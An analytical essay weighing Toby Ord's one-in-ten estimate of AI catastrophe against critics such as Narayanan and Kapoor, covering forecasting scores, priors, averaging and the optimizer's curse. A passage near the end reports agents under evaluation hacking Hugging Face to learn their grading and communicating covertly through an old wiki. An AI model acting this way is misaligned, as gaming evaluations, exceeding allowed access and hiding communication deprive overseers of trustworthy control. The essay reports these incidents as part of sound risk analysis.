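Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, who spent twenty years studying forecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters do useful work even on such events, but they consider AI catastrophe much harder to place in a reference class. People have tried animal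 extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Neither of Ord's factors comes from a count of past cases. His 50% for AGI rests on what experts expect. The closest precedent behind his 20% is a single case, the fate of chimpanzees once humans came along. Ord uses it as a reason to take the danger seriously, which is a use of history that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He doesn't treat it as a frequency, which would put the chance of losing control at 100%.

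In a reply to the essay, Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that many of the most important risks have no clear reference class but that governments have to think about them anyway. One is nuclear escalation, for which the only precedents are several close calls and one war in which a country used nuclear weapons. She cited James Acton, who compared estimating the risk of escalation to predicting the 2024 US election using only the elections held before the electoral system changed in 1804. Acton still thought the attempt worthwhile because it makes people ask how the odds would change if, for example, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea.

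Hickman's other example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus opened a question about an invasion on 11 December 2021. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is decent evidence that forecasts can help, but it does little to weaken the premise. States have invaded their neighbours many times, and the question resolved within eleven weeks, so it belongs with the political events that Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded. The nuclear example is more like AI, but its forecasts have no results yet.

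The blogger Scott Alexander described "reference class tennis" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, an earlier post aimed at the economist Tyler Cowen. Each side answers the other with a different set of past cases, and Alexander said that choosing between the sets takes as much argument as thinking about the question in any other way. That supports the premise, but he denied that people who can't find a base rate may assume they are safe.

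### Calculating from a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story to show that a good enough model of a situation can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. Before a stakeout, Holmes says the chance of catching his man is exactly two-thirds. He can be that precise because he has worked out that the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. That explains all of the man's behaviour, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust holds the jewel.

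They think asteroids are the only existential risk for which anything like this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests and some assumptions from physics then give the size at which the dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Each step concerns a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns for AI are technical progress and how people govern it. Even the attempts to model the arrival of AGI, which don't address whether people would keep control of it, tend to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then to assume a figure for the brain.

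Ord reached his estimate by multiplying 0.5 by 0.2, and both inputs come from judgement. The multiplication would be correct whatever the inputs were. In the exchange under Fodor's essay, Fodor and Shah put their own numbers into the same four steps and got answers that differed by a factor of 24. A more detailed breakdown makes it harder to overlook a possibility, but someone still has to judge how likely each one is. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, 2026) used a taxonomy of the ways humanity might survive to produce rough estimates of p(doom), the informal name for a person's credence in an AI disaster. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on that work, argued that any such estimate is inherently uncertain, and that accounting for the different kinds of uncertainty gives a better idea of how likely doom is.

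A better model wouldn't entirely remove the need for judgement either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that an estimate should allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and that this chance often dominates the estimate when the risk is small and the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and point out that no model can calculate the probability of its own failure. A forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice must therefore guess that probability.

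A commenter under their essay pointed out another reason asteroid risk is easier to estimate. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact without considering human action and then ask how much a deflection mission would help, but AI risk can't be separated from human action this way because people build AI. There isn't even a clean "no safety work" baseline, since companies have to make their products do roughly what customers ask in order to sell them. Ord's estimate already assumes serious efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Even if his 10% were exactly right, a minister could not use it to work out how much a particular law would lower the risk.

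### Trusting someone's judgement

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters are left with what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". As evidence, they cite the most careful forecasting exercise they know of, in which the more worried AI experts gave estimates at least 100 times as high as those of the less worried trained forecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The participants' written reasons also read much like anyone's speculation. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and kill everyone by accident.

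Ord acknowledges that his 20% is a judgement, but his margin of error looks too narrow given this spread. He allowed a factor of 3 either way, while Fodor, who had read his book closely, reached an estimate 200 times lower. The spread shows that informed people can reach very different numbers from the same arguments, but not that Ord is wrong.

Hickman's best argument is that people who give up the numbers still make claims about the future, but in words like "unlikely" or, in Narayanan and Kapoor's own case, "negligible". A survey of 23 NATO officers found that they understood such phrases very differently from one another.

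She imagined two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. A huge AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had expected it, moves only to 10.2%. Her numbers for the first person are inconsistent, because anyone who gives the attack a 1% chance, and would put the risk at one in a thousand after it, must already put the risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times what the first person said. But the mistake supports her argument, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "a real possibility".

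Narayanan and Kapoor answer that numbers confuse people too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. They prefer blunt statements in words, and praise the Center for AI Safety's statement for its bluntness, though they strongly disagree with it. But they needed a number to explain how far they were from Khan, and it puts their own threshold for optimism at about 0.015%. They seem undeniably right that the estimates are personal judgements, but it doesn't follow that leaving a judgement unquantified makes it clearer.

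### Why a good track record wouldn't settle it

A record of correct forecasts on other questions isn't enough to support a number the forecaster can't explain. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces, with no evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Forecasts of extinction also take decades to resolve, and if one came true, nobody would be alive to score it. Researchers can get around the delay with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers and did as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But reciprocal scoring doesn't show that skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

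Their most original argument is that scores are almost blind to exaggeration about rare events. There are two common ways to score a forecast:

- The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

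| Forecast | Brier, event doesn't happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.105 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |

Rare events mostly don't happen, and when they don't, saying 1% instead of one in a million costs a forecaster next to nothing.

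Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer separate sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always knows the true probability and states it. G does the same but never gives a probability below a floor, ε, which they set at 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and they ask how many questions each would have to answer before F had a 95% chance of the better score.

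1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the questions, or one in a hundred.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage is of order ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to about ε² (0.0001) and ε³ (0.000001).
4. Luck matters far more than that. The variance of a score on one question is about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a typical random error of √(0.1/N).
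5. F reliably comes out ahead only once this error is much smaller than the advantage. That takes about 1/ε⁴ questions under the logarithmic score, which is a hundred million, and about 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which is a trillion.

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the calculation leaves out constants. Including them raises the first figure to about two billion, which strengthens the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect from the record that a forecaster systematically exaggerates small risks.

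That is too strong, because the enormous numbers come largely from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so luck on those questions cancels out. F then has a 95% chance of outscoring G after roughly 100,000 questions under either score, and only the thousand or so questions about events below 1% affect the difference. Gross exaggeration takes even fewer questions to detect. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens, that alone is good evidence that the forecasts were too high, because there is less than a 5% chance of this if 1% is right.

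Testing a number as large as Ord's takes even fewer questions. With a floor of 10% instead of 1%, the formulas give ten thousand questions for the logarithmic score and a million for the Brier score. And if someone rated 29 unrelated dangers at 10% each and none of them came about, that would be evidence that the ratings were too high. But Ord has published one table with a handful of estimates, and the period they cover has more than ninety years left. So the premise survives, though for a more ordinary reason than the one in the thought experiment. Scores can expose people who exaggerate, given enough comparable questions, but there aren't any for AI catastrophe.

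Hickman suggested scoring people on the AI questions that do resolve. She thought someone who keeps being surprised by how fast AI advances deserves less trust when they call it hype. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they consider forecasts of AI milestones feasible and useful, but they worry about vague definitions. In 2024 over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought the definition was too weak for it to matter.

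All this bears on Ord's first factor. Forecasters can build a track record by predicting when AI will be able to do particular things, and those with a good record deserve some trust about when AGI will arrive. But they could be right about every milestone and still have no idea whether people would stay in control of AGI.

### Why they suspect the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor think these unreliable estimates are probably too high. One of the main reasons people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce it every day. Within AI safety, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. There is little evidence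 to change their minds afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that published averages will anchor later forecasts, making them agree more closely without anyone having learned anything.

Some of this applies to Ord, who advises an effective altruist organisation and relied partly on alignment researchers for his 20%. This is a reason to discount his number, though it doesn't show by how much. The critics acknowledge in a footnote that there are also reasons to expect underestimates, but they find these less persuasive.

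Their last reason is that logarithmic scoring gives a forecaster with a wide range of estimates an incentive to report the higher end. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. They specify in a footnote that the incentive is to report the mean of the range, although the median might be closer to what we intuitively call a belief. The two can differ greatly. Someone split evenly between 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% has a mean of about 2.8%, even though three of the four values are lower.

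Ord described his 10% estimate as an average over a broad range. An average is the right figure to use when weighing costs against benefits, but someone can give an average of 10% while thinking that the true figure is probably a good deal lower.

### What follows for governments

Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting existential risk as an academic activity, and they think it may help companies. "We only question its use in the context of public policy," they write in the essay. They also say that they don't object in principle, and that better evidence could in theory change the situation, though they don't expect it to.

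They also advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Aryeh Englander objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. Englander accepted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Hickman pressed the same weakness when she asked how much restrictions would increase the risk, if they did.

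The essay's partial answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom have to justify the estimate behind the limits, while people who don't want limits have less to prove. That is a respectable political principle, but it is a separate premise that the unreliability of forecasts doesn't establish. It also can't support the claim that restrictions would backfire, which is itself a claim about existential risk and needs evidence. Englander's objection seems right, and the case against relying on the numbers is stronger without the claim about backfiring.

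Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use the numbers. In a cost-benefit analysis, a 10% chance of some outcome counts as a tenth of its full value. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance would justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, and if everyone who might ever live is counted, existential risk outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. The comparison suits a probability of one in a billion but not one like Ord's, since people routinely insure themselves against risks much smaller than one in ten.

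Ord's policy views may not depend on the exact figure. He said in 2020 that the right actions would be much the same at 2%. He has since argued for a moratorium on superintelligence, the sort of restriction they oppose, so he does need to justify it to them. But he could do that with his arguments about control, without giving a number. They come close to accepting something like this themselves. They write that if they believed the 96% forecast of parity by 2040 in a meaningful sense, they would support making a safe transition to AGI a global priority, and they don't ask for an estimate of the second factor first.

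### Shorter versions of the charge

Others have made the same complaint more simply. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, used a standard formula that defines risk as the probability of a hazard, times the value of what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable that is. He objected that people who quote such numbers specify the hazard only as "AI", and said he couldn't think of anything "similarly bad" to extinction. Ord does define his outcome, but the objection about the hazard applies more strongly to him, since it is unclear which kinds of AI disaster his one in ten includes.

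*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the existential-risk thesis a speculative hypothesis "rather than a demonstrated probability". That is true of Ord's estimate, but he never claimed to have demonstrated it. The paper also says that the thesis distracts from the concentration of computing power and is inflated by a financial bubble. These objections are about who gains from the idea, which doesn't help determine whether it is correct.

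### From forecasts to incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the charge in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations", and they distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled which. When an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, so further observation won't settle much. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and research could establish whether it is. They put catastrophic misalignment in that category, along with the asteroid.

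Ord's 20% presumably reflects, in part, the chance that the problem is real at all. That part could change a lot as researchers learn more, as Ord said of his large, uncertain numbers. But a speculative risk can still be large, and astronomers thought 2% was enough reason to keep measuring.

Instead of cost-benefit analysis, the 2025 essay recommends policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This partly answers Englander's objection. Better early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, for example, would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The answer is only partial because the essay also recommends promoting competition and open releases of models, while admitting that these might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It says that governments should pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

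The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that any argument about its limits would be moot. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues from both sides agreed on much about the near future, including that AI would behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI arrives. They disagree about what happens after that, which is Ord's second factor.

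They also argued in 2025 that a system which badly misread its instructions would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be switched off and redesigned. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes some relevant cases from the following year. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how they were being graded. Other agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate when they weren't supposed to, and attacked a software repository.

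The essay came out on 14 September 2026, the same month an Anthropic safety lead publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kapoor and Narayanan did not respond to that figure directly, according to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026). They argued that AI safety can't depend on alignment alone, and wanted to add controls such as sandboxing and monitoring, AI tools for defenders, and plans for recovering from successful attacks.

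The incidents do begin to change the evidence on Ord's second factor. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge impacts because they have seen many small ones and know how frequency falls as size increases. Researchers now have some small losses of control to study, but nobody knows how the frequency of such incidents falls as their severity rises, or whether a pattern found in today's agents would hold for much more capable ones.

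## The defence of the number as an informed judgement

Ord agrees with his critics that one in ten is a judgement. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to keep his own estimates apart from the scientific figures in his book, such as astronomers' odds of a large asteroid strike. He didn't expect a few pages of argument to compel anyone to share his estimates. But he thought it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a book about these risks and describe them only in words. A writer who calls a risk serious might mean one in a million, which is enough to justify wearing a seatbelt on a drive to the shops, or something far larger.

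That explains why he gave a number, but not why it should be as high as 10% for something that has never happened. His answer depends on what people should believe before they have much evidence.

### Starting without proof

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord why, if the evidence is weak, he wouldn't start with a low estimate and stay close to it. Ord replied that this is a convention of scientific debate, in which scientists treat a radical claim as very unlikely and leave its proponent to prove it. He thought the convention might be useful, for example by preventing false positives, but said that it isn't how a rational person forms beliefs and that people should "take a realistic stance on everything".

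He called his own approach ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A person starts with a prior, the credence they hold before seeing new evidence, and changes it according to how much better the evidence fits one possibility than the other. Suppose Ann starts with a 1% credence in an AI catastrophe and Ben starts with 20%. Both then learn something that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Ann's odds go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5%, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56%. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. After five independent pieces of evidence this strong, Ann would be at 97% and Ben above 99%.

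In most of science, researchers eventually collect enough evidence that their initial probability estimates (priors) stop mattering. Ord said that this can't happen with existential catastrophes, because nobody can observe one and then keep collecting data. Two people who start with different priors may therefore never agree. Ord can use this argument against the charge that his number is irrational, but a sceptic who estimates 0.1% can use it just as well, unless some priors are better than others.

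The philosopher Will MacAskill, who helped start effective altruism with Ord, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century below 1%. He reasoned that if humanity might last a million centuries, the prior chance that this one is the most important is about one in a million, and that vague evidence can't raise it very far. Ord objected that a century in which humanity went extinct would surely count as the most important, so MacAskill's prior would almost rule out extinction this century before anyone had looked at any evidence.

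Ord also pointed out that humanity can go extinct only once, so an early extinction rules out a later one. He preferred a prior that shrinks over time, and he counted people instead of centuries. About 5% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which gives a starting chance close to one in 20 that this is the most important century. That is not the chance of an AI catastrophe. Still, two thoughtful people who knew each other's arguments had chosen priors that differed by a factor of about 50,000.

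Ord accepts tiny numbers where a record supports them. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be much lower than 1% per century. That record is no evidence about the risk from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a mistake called "humility bias" that Ord could be making. In titotal's example, someone asks Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times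 too high. Ord's suggestion that the chance of losing control of AGI should start between 5% and 95% looks a lot like Ed's answer.

Koehler and Wiblin raised a similar worry in the interview, that if uncertainty makes a danger worse, people should be most afraid of whatever they know least about. Ord agreed that uncertainty alone isn't enough. He said he would be much less concerned without two arguments: that humans owe their power to their mental abilities, and that an agent maximising some goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control. He also accepted that someone with no idea what AI will look like shouldn't put the risk at 90%.

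Ord's starting range already takes into account the arguments for worrying about AI, whereas Ed had no argument. This is a better defence than a general appeal to Bayesian reasoning, but it works only if the arguments are good, which Fodor and LeCun disputed.

### The average of a broad range

Ord asked his interviewers to imagine what probability someone much better informed than anyone alive would give. He doesn't know that probability, so he spreads his belief over a broad range of possible values and reports the average. The invented example below produces his number.

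| Possible true risk | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 67% | 10% | 6.7% |
| **Average** | | **10%** |

Someone with these beliefs would say "one in ten" while thinking that the true risk is probably 0.5%, which is also the median. Two-thirds of the 10% comes from the small chance that the situation is dire. The average would fall to about 4% if research ruled out the worst row, and rise to about 24% if it ruled out the mildest.

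Alex Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argued that "means are misleading" when uncertainty is this wide. The essay was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Bates was answering numbers of this kind, not Ord's in particular. The calculation went as follows:

1. Bates took a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen for AI to take over.
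2. Forty-two readers of websites where people discuss AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.
3. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six together.
4. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. Bates's preferred summary was 1.6%.

The low results come from multiplying the answers together. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% can't raise that. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds, an average taken on a logarithmic scale, so very low results lower it much more than they would lower an ordinary average.

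Ord helped to invent the method, which he, Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler used in 2018 to explain why nobody has found aliens. Bates borrowed an illustration from Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but an empty sky wouldn't be surprising, because there was an even chance of none.

This doesn't apply to a risk, as a commenter under the essay explained. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%. The same reasoning rules out 1.6% as the overall probability in Bates's simulations, because the 5% of results at 50% or more alone contribute at least 2.5%. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.65%, which is very close to Ord's figure, but only by coincidence, because Bates's respondents were supposing that AGI exists.

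Another commenter, who worked at the foundation behind the contest, used a bet to show why the choice of average matters. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and each is equally likely. Winning pays $80 and losing costs $20. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5. The geometric method gives about 9%, so someone using it would turn the bet down. *Average probabilities, not log odds* also recommends the ordinary average to someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. That average is 5.5%, while the geometric method gives about 3.2%.

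Bates's simulations also mix answers from different people, as if a person's views on different steps were unrelated. A third commenter imagined Aida, who gives every step 10%, and Bjorn, who gives every step 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should say 47%, but mixing their answers mostly produces small numbers that neither of them believes. Bates called this the strongest argument against the method, and checked it by multiplying each respondent's own answers. The geometric figure rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, and the ordinary average from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

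Nate Silver made much the same mistake in 2015. As titotal recounts, he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as a series of hurdles and giving Trump a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who clears the first few hurdles is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up.

The mean is therefore the right number for deciding what to do now, if the options are fixed and there is no time to learn more. But Bates was right that the spread matters when there is time. Bates compared the situation to owning a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that a careless electrician wired some of the houses nearby. Those have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the others 1%. Expensive insurance might suit a 10% risk, but it would be much more useful to find out who wired the owner's house, because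 the owner could then either relax or rewire it. For AI, Bates thought it would be most useful to find out whether people could contain a system that was trying to take over.

### Whether 2% and 10% are really so close

Ord said that 2% was not very different from his own 10%, both in the evidence needed to move between them and in what people should do. He was right about the evidence. Moving from 2% to 10% changes the odds from 1:49 to 1:9, which takes evidence about five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and one good clue could be enough. Moving from Fodor's 1 in 2,000 to 10% would take evidence about 40 times stronger, so this defence doesn't show that Fodor's disagreement with Ord is small.

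Ord's claim about actions is true of cheap precautions. Bates estimated a lower risk than Ord but agreed with him on this, saying that so many worthwhile measures remain undone that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%.

Ord also gave Wiblin and colleagues a more surprising argument, which covers existential risk as a whole. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, and call it *r*. Humanity will then last 1/*r* centuries on average. Removing this century's risk gives an extra chance *r* of having that future, so the gain is:

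*r* × 1/*r* = 1 century

The gain is the same whatever the risk is. At 10% there is five times as much risk to remove as at 2%, but the future saved is only a fifth as long. If people could halve the risk in *every* century, the work would be worth more at the lower figure, adding 50 centuries at 2% and only 10 at 10%.

Koehler found this suspicious, and Ord conceded that it depends on the risk staying constant. If this century is unusually dangerous and later ones could be safe, reducing the risk now matters more when the risk is higher. Ord thought this view was probably right, and he takes it in his book, where he describes the precipice as a temporary period. If the future beyond it is equally long in both cases, halving a 10% risk is worth five times as much as halving a 2% risk.

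Whether the risk from AI is 10% or 2% also affects priorities. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, so AI is three times as great a threat at 10% but a smaller one at 2%. The lower figure would also reduce his total for all risks from one in six to roughly one in ten.

The size of the estimate matters most for measures that carry risks of their own. A moratorium on advanced AI, for example, might halve the risk from AI but add one percentage point to other existential risks, perhaps by delaying new medicines and vaccines. If the AI risk is 10%, the moratorium would remove five points and add one, for a net reduction of four points, but if the AI risk is 2%, there would be no net reduction. Ord could still argue for a moratorium at 2%, but he would need to show that its side effects were small.

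His own prediction about who will build dangerous AI also counts against treating 2% and 10% as practically the same. He expected the people with the lowest estimates of the danger to go ahead while others held back, and gave 2%, 20% and 50% as examples of what people might believe. Those figures were for the chance of disaster once AGI is possible, and the gaps between them are wider than the gap between 2% and 10%. But if who builds the technology can depend on people's estimates, a fivefold difference could easily matter.

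### Whether the top of the list is too high

AI has the highest estimate in Ord's table, which may be a reason to distrust that estimate. When people rank things by uncertain estimates, the top item tends to be there partly because they overestimated it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Companies allow for a version of it at auctions by bidding less than they think the prize is worth.

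In June 2026, titotal, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the idea to lists like Ord's. The argument, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, rests on a simulation:

1. Invent 100 threats, each with a true risk of at least one in ten million. High risks are rare: for any level of danger, only a tenth as many threats are at least ten times worse.
2. Multiply each true risk by a random error. About two-thirds of the estimates end up within a factor of 100 of the truth.
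3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate, and compare the estimate with its true risk.

In the median run, the top threat's estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In one example, a threat with an estimated risk of 6.6% had a true risk of 0.00002%. With only ten threats, the estimate was still around 1,000 times too high.

The curse is worse for speculative threats. When estimates were typically off by a factor of 10 for half the threats and by a factor of 100 for the other half, the worst-looking threat in the more uncertain half appeared 175 times as dangerous as the worst-looking one in the other half, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. Ord put AI at 100 times the risk of nuclear war. Titotal argued that if Ord's estimate for AI is much shakier than his estimate for nuclear war, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the bigger threat.

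Most replies on the forum were about the simulation's settings. One commenter, dan.pandori, said the settings fully explained the result, because the true risks varied by about two orders of magnitude while the errors spanned eight. titotal then reran the simulation with more varied threats and smaller errors, and the typical overestimate was still by a factor of more than 100.

Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the simulation leaves out high risks almost by assumption. With the original settings, the chance that any given threat has a true risk of 10% or more is one in a million. So titotal began with the kind of sceptical prior that Ord had rejected in 2020, and anyone who starts from that prior will conclude that a 10% estimate is a mistake.

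The usual remedy also shows how much depends on this choice. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing between the options. The table applies this to an estimate of 10%, using the sceptical prior from the simulation and varying only the typical size of the errors.

| About two-thirds of estimates are within | Median true risk | Mean true risk |
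|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 6% | 8% |
| a factor of 3 | 3% | 5% |
| a factor of 10 | 0.05% | 0.6% |

If Ord's errors are usually within the factor of 3 that he allowed himself, even a very sceptical prior leaves a mean risk of about 5%, which he would call close to his own number. If they are more like a factor of 10, the risk falls below 1%. Informed estimates vary widely, which suggests that his errors could well be that large. Some correction for the curse therefore seems right, but 50,000 comes from one set of assumptions, and titotal warned against attaching a precise number to it.

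The curse also doesn't necessarily change what people should work on. MaxReith, another commenter, pointed out that in the basic simulation the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to choose, even though its estimate is far too high. This no longer holds when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as in Ord's table.

### What a bare number leaves out

The factor of 3 can be read more charitably, as a guide to how much Ord's own answer might vary. In the example with the three possible risks, the true value could be anywhere from 0.5% to 67%, but the average of the range might still be fairly stable. Shah, for instance, thought that his own answer might vary by about a factor of two with the time of day. Ord's margin is believable in this sense, but not as a guide to how far he might be from the truth, which is how most readers would understand it.

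Answers can also change a great deal with how the question is asked. titotal describes a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%. When the institute gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Ord was less exposed to this problem than most people, since his table goes down to one in a billion for exploding stars. But a percentage given in answer to a journalist's question may depend heavily on the format.

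The more serious problem with a judgement is that readers can't always see the reasons for it. If Ord gives only a figure of 20%, a critic can't tell which of his beliefs to dispute. Shah was glad that Fodor had set out his reasoning. Comparing their estimates for each step, rather than only their totals, showed that they disagreed most about whether an AI takeover would be permanent.

A number without reasons can also spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor feared. titotal imagines a prominent thinker's guess of 5% becoming a moderate consensus without anyone adding evidence. Jack_S thought this poorly explained concern about AI, because researchers from different backgrounds had judged the arguments for themselves, and their estimates were independent enough to weaken the curse. The estimates can't be entirely independent, though, because many of those researchers had read the same arguments and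 heard one another's numbers.

Some alignment researchers have given more than a total credence. Shah gave the steps behind his, and Paul Christiano said how much he thought concerted effort could help. Other people can argue with these estimates and change them when new evidence arrives, which is difficult with a bare "one in ten".

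## What surveys of AI researchers show about ten percent

No survey appears to have asked machine learning researchers what they thought of Ord's one-in-ten estimate. But in 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts, the research group that had interviewed Shah, asked thousands of them for their own estimates, using several wordings of the question. The median answer was usually 5%, half of Ord's figure, though the mean was usually well above 5%.

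### Four wordings

AI Impacts ran the first of these surveys from 12 June to 3 August 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). In October 2023 it added four more publication venues and contacted around 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

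Both surveys repeated the 2016 question whose 5% median Ord cites. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts wanted to know what people meant by the worst outcome, so in 2022 it added two direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the other as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 2023 survey added a third, which repeated the question about future AI advances with the words "within the next 100 years". Each respondent saw only one of these direct questions.

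| What the question asked about | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
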